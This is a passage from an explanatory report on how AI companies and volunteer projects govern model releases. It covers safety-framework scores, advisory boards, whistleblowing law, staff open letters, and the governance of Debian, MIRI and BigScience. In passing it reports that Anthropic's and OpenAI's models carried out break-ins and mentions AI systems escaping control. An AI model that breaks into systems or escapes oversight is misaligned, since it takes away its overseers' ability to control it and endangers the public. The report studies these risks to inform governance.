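| Cohere | 7% | 0% | 10% or less |

The median score was 20%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every governance criterion would have scored 75%, so most could improve a great deal by copying existing provisions. The companies were strongest on rules for deciding whether a model may go ahead, where most scored at least 50%. They were much weaker on who can challenge that decision, and seven scored 10% or less for having any function that could push back against management.

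These figures measure what companies have written, and a company may do better or worse in practice. DeepMind's review committee apparently helped to shape the AlphaFold release, although DeepMind scored only 12%. xAI, by contrast, promised in its framework to share evaluation results, then released its Grok 4 model without the document that normally contains them. The scores also don't measure the quality of audits, since a company gets credit for promising an audit even if it hires auditors who know little about AI.

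The scores for G42 and Anthropic need particular caution. G42, an Emirati company, came second on governance, but the researchers work for SaferAI, an organisation that helped to write G42's framework. They disclose this and publish their reasons for every score, so readers can check whether they were too generous. Anthropic's score is for the version of its policy that it replaced in February 2026.

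### Do advisers restrain companies or only make them look good?

Critics use the term "ethics washing" for ethical principles that serve mainly as public relations, and the same complaint applies to advisory bodies. A company can get credit for consulting respected people while keeping every decision for itself. In 2022, when Axon's ethics board had been working for three years, the company announced plans to put Taser-armed drones in schools without consulting the board. Nine of the eleven members resigned. Axon later created a new council that gives feedback on a limited number of products.

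Defenders of advisory bodies can reply that advice works through information and reputation. Executives who don't want to cause harm may change a plan once an adviser points out a danger they had missed, even if the adviser has no veto. If executives refuse to listen, advisers can publish their objections or resign, and employees or shareholders may then take up their concerns. Schuett and colleagues list all of these as ways to put pressure on a company that has no legal duty to follow the advice.

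Information probably helps most when executives are still undecided, and it helps less when they think delay will let a competitor win. According to the *Book review*, Mallaby concluded that the incentives for gradualism "crumbled" once consumers had embraced ChatGPT, and five months later Hassabis told him, "This is wartime". An adviser who then recommends three more months of testing is asking executives to risk losing to a competitor, even if the evidence for testing is good.

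Reputational pressure works only if the public can find out about a disagreement. The secrecy around DeepMind's ethics board made this unlikely. Axon's advisers made their disagreement public, but they gave up their access to the company when they resigned, so they could use the threat of resignation only once.

The critics are therefore mostly right about decisions on which a company expects to gain or lose a lot. Advisers would be more likely to influence these decisions if companies had to consult them first and let them publish their advice without permission, except for details that would help an attacker. The company would still make the final decision. Yet Stelling and colleagues found that none of the twelve companies had promised in its framework to let outside evaluators report independently and without suppression. OpenAI is bringing assessors inside the company and has since agreed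 with them on protocols for the timing of publication.

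## Staff dissent: objection, resignation and whistleblowing

Employees see a model's test results before any adviser or director does, but few have a say in its release. An employee who thinks a safety decision is wrong can argue against it or leave. The economist Albert Hirschman compared these two responses in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), a book about what people do when an organisation they depend on gets worse.

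Exit means leaving the organisation, as when a customer switches brands or an employee resigns. Voice means trying to change it through complaint, argument or protest. Loyalty is an attachment that makes people put off leaving, which gives them more reason to speak up.

Suppose a tester at an AI company believes managers cut an important test short. In Hirschman's terms, she uses voice if she complains to the safety group, and exit if she takes a job elsewhere. If she thinks the company is still more careful than its competitors, loyalty will probably make her stay and argue for longer. Hirschman thought managers listen more to people who could leave but haven't yet. However, the people who care most about quality also tend to leave first, so the organisation loses its best critics.

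Some people who leave an organisation are also still affected by what it does. Parents who move a child to a private school still live among people educated in the public schools. Similarly, quitting over a catastrophic risk does not make a researcher any safer from it, so she may keep speaking out after she leaves, or stay and try to prevent something worse. Hirschman was wary of this reason for staying because it is also a convenient excuse for keeping a good job. He thought too few American officials had resigned in protest over the Vietnam War.

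| Form of dissent | Audience | Legal protection | Likely cost to the employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal objection | Managers, a safety group or the board | Some, if it concerns a breach of law or certain dangers | Promotion, or sometimes the job |
| Public dissent | The press and the public | Little, and a confidentiality agreement may forbid it | The job, and possibly a lawsuit |
| Whistleblowing | A public authority, or someone inside who can investigate | The strongest, but only for certain people and subjects | Legal fees and future work |
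| Resignation | The employer, and the public if the employee explains | Old agreements may still restrict what the person says | Salary, unvested shares and access to information |

These forms overlap. A report to a manager can legally count as whistleblowing, and a resignation can be a way to get public attention.

### Exit agreements and the right to warn

In 2024 OpenAI was asking departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo refused, although this put at risk nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on the agreements.

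Under OpenAI's exit agreements, employees who resigned over safety could keep their vested equity only if they told no one why, so the public could not distinguish them from people who had left for a better job. Because the law offered Kokotajlo little protection, he used publicity to get OpenAI to back down.

In June 2024 he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing concerns, and that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body, and not to punish staff who went public after other channels had failed.

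Dropping the exit agreements did not protect people who were still employed. In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues, who want a federal whistleblower law, point out that almost nobody outside the company can prove whether this was retaliation. Employees who worked with her can't tell either, and some may decide not to raise objections themselves.

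### Letters with many signatures

Signing a letter with hundreds of colleagues is safer than objecting alone, because a company can't easily fire them all. Nearly 1,000 employees of Google and OpenAI signed "We Will Not Be Divided", a letter urging their companies to resist US military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). More than 600 Google employees separately asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to reject classified military work (Lau and Frame, 2026, *May 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

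In early May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies, including Google and OpenAI, to use their AI on classified networks. The letters did not stop the deals, though they may have affected the terms.

The letter "Pacing the Frontier", published on 28 July 2026, had a much friendlier reception. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) counted 1,134 signers that day, all from companies building advanced models. They asked the US government to support an international effort to create ways of deliberately slowing AI development. They were particularly worried about AI systems that design their own successors faster than people can understand or control them. Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) reported that the letter did not ask any company to slow down at that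 point.

The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to the work, in a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter is therefore good evidence that concern reaches the top of these companies, but it is weak evidence that staff can change a decision their executives want to make, since nobody had to give up a launch or a contract.

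Even so, almost a quarter of the signers did not give their names publicly. The copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) shows 267 anonymous signers. It also shows 533 signers from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Some of the anonymous signers may have feared their employers, but others may just have wanted to avoid attention from strangers.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

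One of the named signers from Anthropic was Jacob Coxon, a researcher in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of data. He resigned six weeks later, on 8 September. He wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI, where he had also worked, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026).

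Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* reports that the main post drew more than 125 million views. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and employees' equity did not begin to vest until six. He gave up his equity by leaving, but he could also say that he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation of the company.

Coxon said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors. He worried that a company under pressure to race would have to cut corners or skip steps in oversight. His resignation was therefore a warning about incentives from someone who knew the work. It gave regulators no particular decision to investigate as a breach of Anthropic's rules.

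Evan Hubinger, who leads work at Anthropic on testing its alignment methods, publicly agreed with Coxon but stayed at the company. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) reports that he said Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He also put the risk that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Hubinger kept his access to the company's models and researchers, while Coxon gained an audience and the freedom to criticise without risking his job. Hubinger kept his job after saying this, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates quite severe public criticism, at least from a senior researcher whose views its leaders partly share.

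Coxon conceded that his resignation would not slow the AI race, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. He used it to urge researchers who remained to "call for different conditions", as Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic researcher quits over 'irresponsible' AI race* reports.

Days later, Amodei called for the industry to slow its progress and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access to Anthropic. Given the timing, the resignation may have added pressure. But Amodei had other reasons to act. He had signed the July letter, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had disclosed break-ins by their models over the summer.

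### Reporting channels and the law

Some laboratories set up internal channels before the law required them. The 2024 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy let staff anonymously report suspected breaches to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to the board if the report was about that officer. The company also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public.

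California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations, with stricter rules for those whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. These larger developers must give certain employees an internal channel for anonymously reporting a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law's AI rules. According to the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1*, they must update whoever made the report every month on the investigation, and share reports and responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, except with any officer or director accused in a report.

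The quarterly rule could help directors who otherwise hear only what the chief executive tells them. But a model could be released less than three months after failing a test, so urgent warnings would need to reach directors sooner. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a company may be able to work out who wrote an anonymous report, and that the law does not explicitly forbid it from trying. For example, a detailed complaint about a test that only four people ran would probably have come from one of them.

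SB 53 gives special protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a catastrophic risk to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with the right authority, even if nobody has broken the law. The risk must be that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as an AI system helping with a biological weapon or escaping control.

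An older law protects other employees in California when they report illegal conduct. It now covers more, because SB 53 legally requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. A recruiter who learns that such a company skipped a test it promised in its framework can report the breach to the attorney general, but she probably has no protection for saying that the promised test is too weak. The OpenAI executive's concern about child safety would probably fall outside the rule on catastrophic risk, though she could have reported any breach of law.

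An employee who alleges retaliation must show that their report contributed to it. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for legitimate reasons. This helps employees considerably, because the company holds most of the evidence about its motives. Employees can also win damages and legal fees. But the state can fine a developer at most $10,000 for retaliation, compared with up to $1 million for other violations of SB 53.

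Contractors, volunteers and outside evaluators don't have these protections, although a contractor who works full-time for one company might persuade a court that they are an employee. This is a serious gap because companies often use contractors to test models for dangerous behaviour. A panel convened by California's governor had recommended protecting contractors and third parties too, according to San Francisco Public Press's *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

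SB 53 also does not explicitly protect anyone who goes to the press, even when danger is imminent. The signers of the 2024 letter got part of the anonymous channel they wanted, but not the right to warn the public after that channel fails.

Later laws and proposals go further in places:

- Illinois's SB 315 takes effect in January 2027 and largely copies California's protections. METR (2026) notes that it also bans retaliation for good-faith disclosure of a violation without specifying whom the employee must tell, so it may protect someone who tells the press.
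- The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and volunteers as well as employees when they report breaches of the EU laws it covers.
- The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would cover independent contractors and former employees. It was still pending on 5 November 2026, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* quotes its wording on a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, which would let people report many risks that fall below California's threshold.

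Legal protection after a dismissal may come too late to affect the model. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that companies record each objection before the decision, and that an outside supervisor keep the objector's name private. They compare this with Toyota's "andon cord", which any worker on the line can pull to stop production without being punished. Stopping a training run costs much more than stopping a car line, so an AI company might reasonably want a quick second opinion before a single objection halts a run, but it could still promise not to punish the objector.

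### Can staff check a board?

One view is that skilled employees can restrain a reckless board even without a vote. Skilled researchers are scarce, so if enough of them refuse to work on a model, executives may have to delay it, whatever the board has decided. Staff also know more than directors about where the tests are weak.

A threat to resign is weaker when only a few people make it. Ten resignations from a company of several thousand might delay a project by a few weeks, and each person who leaves makes a personal sacrifice for a benefit that everyone shares. Who leaves also matters. A company that loses the engineers who train its models may miss a launch date, but if it loses its safety testers, it may launch on time with worse tests. The people most worried about safety may therefore have less bargaining power than colleagues who want to move faster.

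Researchers can also move to a more careful competitor. Coxon had done this earlier in 2026, when he left OpenAI for Anthropic partly because of its reputation for safety. Moves like his reward a careful company with talent, which gives others a reason to improve. But they also help the careful company build more powerful models, and in Coxon's opinion Anthropic then joined the same race.

Equity pay makes objecting more expensive. Guggenheim (2026) reported in *AI & Tech Brief* that many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic were about to become worth tens of millions of dollars or even billions. If an employee with $10 million of shares supports delaying a model, and the delay lowers the share price by 5%, the employee loses $500,000. Wealth can also make people more independent, since someone who has already sold $10 million of shares can afford to lose a salary. Shares that have not vested,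 or that an employee can't yet sell, give the company more influence over that employee.

Confidentiality also weakens public warnings by making them hard to check, since an employee who publishes test results may face a lawsuit or help an attacker. Most people who read Coxon's posts could check little of what he said and had to decide whether to trust him.

Even when staff have power, they may not use it for safety. In November 2023 OpenAI's employees helped defeat the directors who had dismissed Sam Altman, and Anthropic's employees may be able to join the founders in overruling the company's trust. A board that wants to delay a popular model needs information from its staff, but also protection from them.

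Staff can provide that information through protected reports without threatening to leave. According to Mira Murati, for example, Altman said a model could skip a safety review. If a published framework required such a review, a safety employee in California could now report the matter anonymously, and the report would go to the other directors but not to the accused chief executive.

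## Volunteers: contribution without employment

A volunteer who tests a model lacks the whistleblower protections that California gives employees, but can refuse a task or leave without losing a salary. Any further influence volunteers have depends on how much information and decision-making power the project gives them.

The table compares volunteers with other people who support an organisation.

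| Role | What they give | What they usually learn | What they may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employee | Work, for a salary | What the job requires, often in confidence | Whatever managers delegate |
| Contractor | A defined piece of work, for a fee | What the contract covers | Mostly how to do that work |
| Donor | Money | What the organisation reports | Whether to give again |
| Volunteer | Unpaid work | What is public, plus what coordinators share | Which tasks to accept |
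| Voting member | Often work or a fee | What the rules entitle members to see | Who leads, and sometimes the rules |

Some people have two of these roles, and others fit none of them well. The Singularity Institute, a charity that wanted to build a safe AGI, gave its visiting fellows room, board and, if they needed it, airfare, but no other stipend, according to *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows, on a rolling basis* (Salamon, 2009). The fellows had no salary but depended on the institute for housing.

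### Groups without formal leaders

Volunteer groups often start without formal leaders, since nobody has the power that comes with paying wages. In the early 1970s, Jo Freeman described in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness* (reprinted as Freeman, 2019) how the women's liberation movement had made leaderless groups its main form of organisation, in reaction to a society its members found overstructured.

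*The Tyranny of Structurelessness* argues that every group has a structure and can only choose whether to have a formal one. Without a formal structure, an informal one still develops and becomes the basis for an elite. In an AI project with 40 volunteers and no rules, for example, four friends who talk every evening might settle the release date in a private chat. The other volunteers can't vote them out because they were never appointed, and a newcomer may not even know that the four made the decision.

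Freeman's remedy was to make the rules for decisions explicit and open to everyone. In a passage that FLOSS Manuals' *Collaborative Futures* reprints, she concedes that formal rules usually leave the informal structure in place, but argues that they make it harder for that structure to dominate and give members a way to challenge the people in it.

Some activists thought this solution was worse than the problem. According to the introduction to Freeman and Levine (1984), a pamphlet that pairs the essay with Cathy Levine's reply, Levine saw the solution as a return to stifling bureaucracy. Freeman made an exception for consciousness-raising groups, in which women discussed their own experiences. Levine's worry is reasonable for a group like that, whose decisions mostly affect its members. It is less persuasive for a project that publishes AI models, because outsiders bear some of the risk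 and need to know who is responsible.

### How Debian's volunteers wrote a constitution

Debian is a free operating system that volunteers have been building since 1993. In *The Emergence of Governance in an Open Source Community*, O'Mahony and Ferraro studied 13 years of its history to see how such a community acquires leaders and rules. They used interviews, election platforms and more than 17,000 messages. By then Debian had over 1,000 members in more than 40 countries.

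At first Debian's founder listened to contributors and had the final say. When he left in 1996, he made a trusted lieutenant leader without a vote. The new leader began calling himself president and started several projects to manage Debian's growth, and members objected. "You had to lead where people would follow otherwise they would just walk off," he recalled. He proposed an elected board of directors, partly so that he would no longer be the only person with real authority. But over the following months, members lost faith in him and persuaded him to withdraw from the leadership election.

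His successor led the drafting of a constitution, which 357 developers ratified. It created an elected project leader, who serves for a year, and limited the leader's power in four ways:

- The leader's decisions must be consistent with the consensus among developers.
- The leader follows the same rules as other members and has no extra say over what goes into the code.
- Members can overrule or remove the leader through a vote called a general resolution.
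- A separate technical committee settles technical disputes, and needs a three-quarters majority to overrule a developer.

Members used general resolutions only five times in eight years. In 2006 a group of developers tried to remove the leader by general resolution and lost. Both sides learn from such a vote how much support they have before anyone has to resign. OpenAI's directors had no such vote in 2023, and learned how little support they had only after they had dismissed Sam Altman.

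Election turnout was between 51% and 60% in the early years and later fell to 43%, even though voting stayed open for three weeks so that occasional contributors could take part. At 43% turnout, a candidate can win a two-person contest with votes from just over a fifth of the members.

Members' choices also differed from what they said they wanted. Many praised hands-off leadership, but no candidate who promised it ever won a majority. The share of candidates' platform text devoted to organisational problems rose from 37% in 1999 to 73% in 2006.

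O'Mahony and Ferraro analysed data on 815 developers in 2003 to find out who gained authority in practice. Developers were more likely to join the leadership team if many people used their software or if they had met more of the other developers in person. Writing more pieces of software did not make them more likely to join. Each additional person a developer had met raised the odds of joining by about 6%. Members of the team had met 43 others on average, compared with fewer than ten for developers as a whole. Fewer than 1% of the developers were on the team, so the exact figures depend on very few people.

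Voters may trust people they have met, or candidates who meet many people may be better at asking for votes. Either way, a volunteer who can't afford to travel is at a disadvantage. One candidate complained in 2004 that merit should not depend on nationality or on friendships outside the internet. Debian's constitution therefore limited informal power without removing it, much as Freeman expected. In *The institutions of open source software*, Mateos-Garcia and Steinmueller found that the institutions that helped Debian grow also led to conflict.

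Some of those meetings had a security purpose. From 2000, new members had to meet an existing member, who checked their government identification and digitally signed their cryptographic key, a code that proves who sent a message. *Managing the Boundary of an 'Open' Project* explains that an open project needs to control its membership because someone might join to plant a back door. A volunteer AI project has a similar problem if it gives newcomers access to a model it has not yet decided to release.

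### The Singularity Institute's early years

Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence on 27 July 2000. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. According to *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's tax filings until 2006 gave its purpose as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By "Friendly", the institute meant having goals compatible with what humans want.

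The Singularity Institute began accepting donations in 2001. It appointed a volunteer coordinator, Christian Rovner, in September 2002 and started a mailing list for volunteers that October. The next spring, Yudkowsky told supporters that the institute needed an executive director, and Tyler Emerson took the job in 2004. Michael Anissimov, a volunteer, became advocacy director a month later. The contents page of the institute's May newsletter, *The SIAI Voice* (2004), lists recent donors, volunteers' contributions, a volunteer meeting and new tasks for volunteers.

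Volunteering could lead to a job. *SIAI call for skilled volunteers and potential interns* offered a summer of projects in the San Francisco Bay Area with "some possibility of staying on thereafter". *Call for new SIAI Visiting Fellows* (Salamon, 2009) describes how 15 readers of Less Wrong, a website about rational thinking that Yudkowsky founded, gathered in a house in Santa Clara in the summer of 2009 to work on projects for the institute. Other volunteers did small jobs from home. *New SI publications design*, for example, asks for help reformatting old papers and says such requests went out only a few times a month.

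The institute got less help with its own management. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, someone who had been involved in the fellowship programme recalled that its scoring system rewarded conference papers and popular posts on Less Wrong, but gave fellows nothing for finding and fixing a problem in how the institute worked. The commenter had offered to help run the institute, but was told they were "too competent" and should start another business.

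The board and advisers provided little oversight either. The board began meeting monthly only in February 2010, after a new employee, Amy Willey, helped build what Luke Muehlhauser later called a "real" board. Muehlhauser joined as an intern in April 2011 and became executive director that November. When he phoned the institute's advisers, most said that nobody there had ever asked for their advice.

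### Karnofsky's criticism and the institute's reply

Holden Karnofsky ran GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends some of them to donors. Supporters of the Singularity Institute had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) declined to recommend the institute and said that withholding money from it would probably serve its mission better than donating.

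He complained that the organisation had few impressive endorsements and had not set itself goals that outsiders could check. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but he saw no achievements to support this. He also objected that it spent much of its time on things other than AI. In an earlier interview, GiveWell had asked the institute to describe its activities, and the first one it listed was a plan for an expert panel on subjects such as nutrition, according to the notes in Karnofsky (2011).

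The most concrete complaint was about the theft of $118,803 from the institute in 2009, equal to about 22% of its $541,080 budget that year. Karnofsky blamed poor hiring or poor financial controls, and said the institute had not publicly explained what had happened.

Karnofsky also objected to the plan itself. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and relevantly experienced people checked the institute's argument that its AGI was safe, he put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90%, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them and correct mistakes along the way. He thought developers should build AI as a tool that recommends actions and leaves people to carry them out. On this view, better management would not have made any AGI the institute built safe to switch on.

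Many supporters replied that the goal was so important that even a tiny chance of success justified a donation. Karnofsky (2016) recalled that most supporters he met relied mainly on this argument, which he rejected. The argument also weakens accountability, because donors who accept it have little reason to stop giving when an organisation is badly run.

Muehlhauser read a draft of the criticism and generally agreed with what it said about the institute's past competence. In a comment on Karnofsky's post, he listed changes the institute had made since September 2011. It now had a board-approved strategic plan, monthly progress reports, a donor database and records of what its main projects cost. It had consolidated its bank accounts, and three or four people checked them regularly. He said the theft happened in 2010 and that the institute had won court judgments to recover much of the money.

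Yudkowsky responded that the institute could not have improved in this way without more funding than it had received in earlier years. Muehlhauser disagreed, because many of the changes had cost very little and came straight from a beginner's guide to running nonprofits. Yudkowsky replied that he had known he could not run the organisation himself, and that the money had let it survive until it found someone who could. Another commenter, who had seen Wikimedia charities develop in much the same way, said many small charities take years to become professionally managed. These accounts may all be true, since even inexpensive reforms required someone to notice that they were missing and have the authority to make them.

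Karnofsky also promised to read a reply of up to 50,000 words, provided that the institute's executive director or a majority of its board had endorsed it. Volunteers could comment as much as they liked, but they could not commit the institute to a reply.

### MIRI's donors and aims since then

Donors now have far more information. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* links to tax filings for every year from 2000 to 2022 and to independent accountants' reports from 2012 onwards. It also reports 4,488 donors since the institute's founding and names most of those who gave at least $500,000, although two cryptocurrency investors remain anonymous.

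Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky went on to lead, is one of the largest donors. It had given MIRI more than $14.7 million by July 2022, according to EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Unlike a volunteer who formats papers, a donor that size can affect MIRI's plans by not renewing a grant. Smaller donors can at least ask questions in public. Under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025), a commenter asked which past projects had failed and how MIRI had divided its budget among them.

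MIRI no longer tries to build an AGI. By April 2026 MIRI was saying on its website that its efforts had failed to prevent an emergency, and that the only reasonable response was to stop AI development until someone solved the alignment problem. Its priority had become informing the public.

### OpenCog and votes by token holders

Ben Goertzel, whose AGI research the Singularity Institute had funded, launched OpenCog in 2008 as an open-source AGI project that combined volunteers with paid developers. Everyone could read and copy the code, but a paid developer might spend 40 hours a week on it and a volunteer only four. The paid developers would therefore come to know the software better and would probably have more say in what to build next.

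Goertzel later co-founded SingularityNET, an online marketplace for AI services that issued its own cryptocurrency token. Holders of the token can vote on some proposals. In 2024 they approved a plan to merge it with the tokens of two other projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, as part of an alliance to develop advanced AI.

In token voting, influence usually depends on how many tokens someone holds. Suppose a project has issued 1 billion tokens and holders use 200 million of them in a vote. Whoever controls just over 100 million, about 10% of all the tokens, can decide the result. If three investors together hold that many, they can outvote 30,000 smaller holders, and the organisers can still report that thousands of people took part.

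Debian can give each member one vote because it checks who its members are. An anonymous token system can't easily limit each person to one vote, since one person could open 100 accounts. Allocating votes by the number of tokens held solves that problem but lets people buy influence, including people who have never worked on the project and would not be affected by its mistakes.

Ocean Protocol left the alliance in October 2025, and a public dispute followed over its use of tokens. The holders' approval in 2024 had not committed it to staying. We can also learn little from that vote about safety decisions, because holders were voting on a token merger, not on whether a particular model was safe to release.

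### Could volunteers restrain a dangerous project?

Volunteers have some financial independence because, unlike employees who own shares, they usually lose no money if a project delays a release. But a volunteer who hopes for a job, as some at the Singularity Institute must have, still has a reason to please the people in charge. Volunteers may also care about their reputation in the community, which is hard to keep while opposing a popular project.

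A large group of volunteers can look at a project from more angles than a small staff can, but this helps only if they can see the relevant information. Many of the institute's supporters discussed its ideas in detail, but they could not see its bank accounts, so they could not spot the theft. Karnofsky, by contrast, based his criticism entirely on public information. To check an AI model, volunteers would need access to its test results, and someone would have to ask them to review those results before the release.

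Volunteers can leave easily, and Debian's second leader had to take that seriously. Their threat to leave is strongest while a project still needs their work. Once a model is trained, the person who controls the publishing account could release it even if 30 of its 40 contributors left in protest. Their departure might make the release easier, because fewer people would be left to object.

Responsibility is also harder to assign. If 12 volunteers each test a different part of a model, they may all assume someone else is judging whether the tests are adequate. A project can avoid this by naming one person who must approve the release and another who can stop it. Those two need enough time to do the job, which favours people without demanding work or young children. A project that discovers a dangerous flaw in a published system may have to act the same day, whereas Debian could leave a vote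 open for three weeks.

Volunteers who haven't signed a confidentiality agreement are generally freer than employees to warn the public, but also freer to publish a finding that would help an attacker. An organisation that keeps most of its research private, as MIRI decided to do in 2018, can't easily share it with everyone who offers to help. It has to choose its volunteers more carefully, which leaves fewer people to check its work.

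There is very little evidence on how well volunteers handle safety decisions. O'Mahony and Ferraro studied who gained authority in Debian, but did not test whether its elected leaders made better decisions than appointed ones would have. Debian's members were producing an operating system, and the Singularity Institute never had an AGI to release. Volunteer groups that trained language models, such as EleutherAI, did have to decide whether to publish models that other people might misuse.

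## Collective decisions about releasing models in volunteer-run projects

A volunteer group has no employer to decide whether a model or dataset is safe to release, so its members need their own way of deciding. Some groups vote, some work by consensus, discussing a proposal until nobody has a serious objection left, and some let anyone who has the files publish them.

Suppose nine contributors have trained an unsafe model. Each has a 10% chance of misjudging a model's safety, whether it is safe or unsafe, and they make their mistakes independently. The chance that they release the model depends heavily on the rule they use to decide.

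| Rule | Chance of releasing an unsafe model | Chance of blocking a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Any one contributor can release it | 61% | Almost 0 |
| A majority must approve | 0.09% | 0.09% |
| Any one contributor can block it | Almost 0 | 61% |

Real contributors don't make mistakes independently, because they read the same test results. If the tests miss a danger, all nine contributors may miss it, and then none of these rules will help.

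### BigScience

BigScience was a research collaboration that ran from 2021 to 2022 and trained BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters. It grew out of talks between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the organisations behind Jean Zay, a French public supercomputer. The project received computing time through a public grant, and support from Hugging Face and the contributors' own organisations.

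More than 1,200 people registered for the BigScience project. In a case study, some of its organisers could trace direct contributions to the published results to 365 of those people (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022, *BigScience*).

The group had decided to publish before it had a model to test. *BLOOM* (Le Scao, Fan and colleagues, 2022) describes its goal as "the public release of an LLM" (large language model). Contributors could still influence what went into the model and on what terms others could use it, but anyone who opposed publishing such a model at all was opposing the project's purpose.

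Ten proposed working groups grew into 30, covering subjects such as data, engineering, evaluation and law. Participants did much of their work in writing, so that people in different time zones could take part. Before going ahead with a decision, they were supposed to address every concern raised by anyone it directly affected or anyone with relevant expertise.

This rule gave an objector some power, but not a veto. Suppose an evaluator had worried that nobody had tested BLOOM for abusive output in one of its 46 languages. The group could have delayed the release, or it could have considered the concern addressed after adding a warning to the model card, which describes the model's uses and limits. Akiki and colleagues do not explain who would have made the final decision if the evaluator thought a warning was not enough.

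BigScience also wrote an ethical charter, with values such as openness, inclusivity and responsibility. Its drafters alternated between live meetings and written comments, and more people joined in once there was a first draft to discuss. The group adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached contributors who had no time for ethical debates but left less room to discuss individual points. According to *Stronger Together* (Pistilli, Jernite and colleagues, 2023), a member who disagreed with one of the values had a right to object "at appropriate times and places".

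Consensus worked badly when the group was short of time. The supercomputer was available only for a limited period, so the training data had to be ready by a fixed date. Contributors had to work out much of the data governance while they were collecting the data, although ideally they would have agreed on it first. When consensus was too slow to meet a deadline, Hugging Face often used its own resources to solve the problem. Two of its employees also managed the programme. Akiki and colleagues, three of whom worked at Hugging Face, doubt that the project would have achieved as much without this help. The company therefore had a lot of informal influence over a project officially run by consensus.

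At the end, 24 participants answered a survey. They were happy with communication within their working groups but much less happy with communication between groups, and many wanted more steering. The survey is weak evidence about the other 1,200 because so few people replied. Still, poor communication between groups matters for safety, because the people who find a problem may not be the ones who can fix it.

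BLOOM's model card was dated 6 July 2022, five days before the planned release. It warned that the model could produce hateful language and present false information as fact. It also said that more evaluation metrics would follow once the evaluation protocol was complete, so the group was ready to publish before finishing all its planned tests.

### BLOOM's licence

BigScience tried to reduce misuse of BLOOM through a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which lets anyone copy, alter and share the model but forbids 13 kinds of use. For example, users may not use BLOOM to give medical advice or predict whether someone will commit a crime. Anyone who passes the model on must impose the same restrictions.

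BLOOM's licence restricts uses that the BigScience community "was reluctant to enable", according to BigScience's explanation in the OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI*. The licence probably made consensus easier, because contributors who worried about misuse could accept a restricted release. But it could only deter people who cared about breaking it, so it was unlikely to stop someone using BLOOM for fraud, who was already breaking the law.

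It is also unclear who could enforce the licence. BigScience never became a legal entity, partly because setting one up would have taken too long. Staying informal made it easier for people with jobs in industry to join, but the project couldn't pay its contributors, and no organisation could sue or be sued on its behalf. The licence names "the participants of BigScience" as the party granting it. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), a commentary on a later version, explains that by default the owner of the intellectual property can sue, and that the owner might be the original contributors or later developers. Pistilli and colleagues leave enforcement out of their research because the law varies so much between countries.

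If a clinic used BLOOM to advise patients and harmed one of them, it would have broken the licence, but the contributors would first have to work out which of them could sue. The patient would also struggle to hold any contributor liable, because the licence disclaims liability as far as the law allows. The charter makes contributors individually and collectively responsible for their work, but this commitment is moral and would not help the patient in court.

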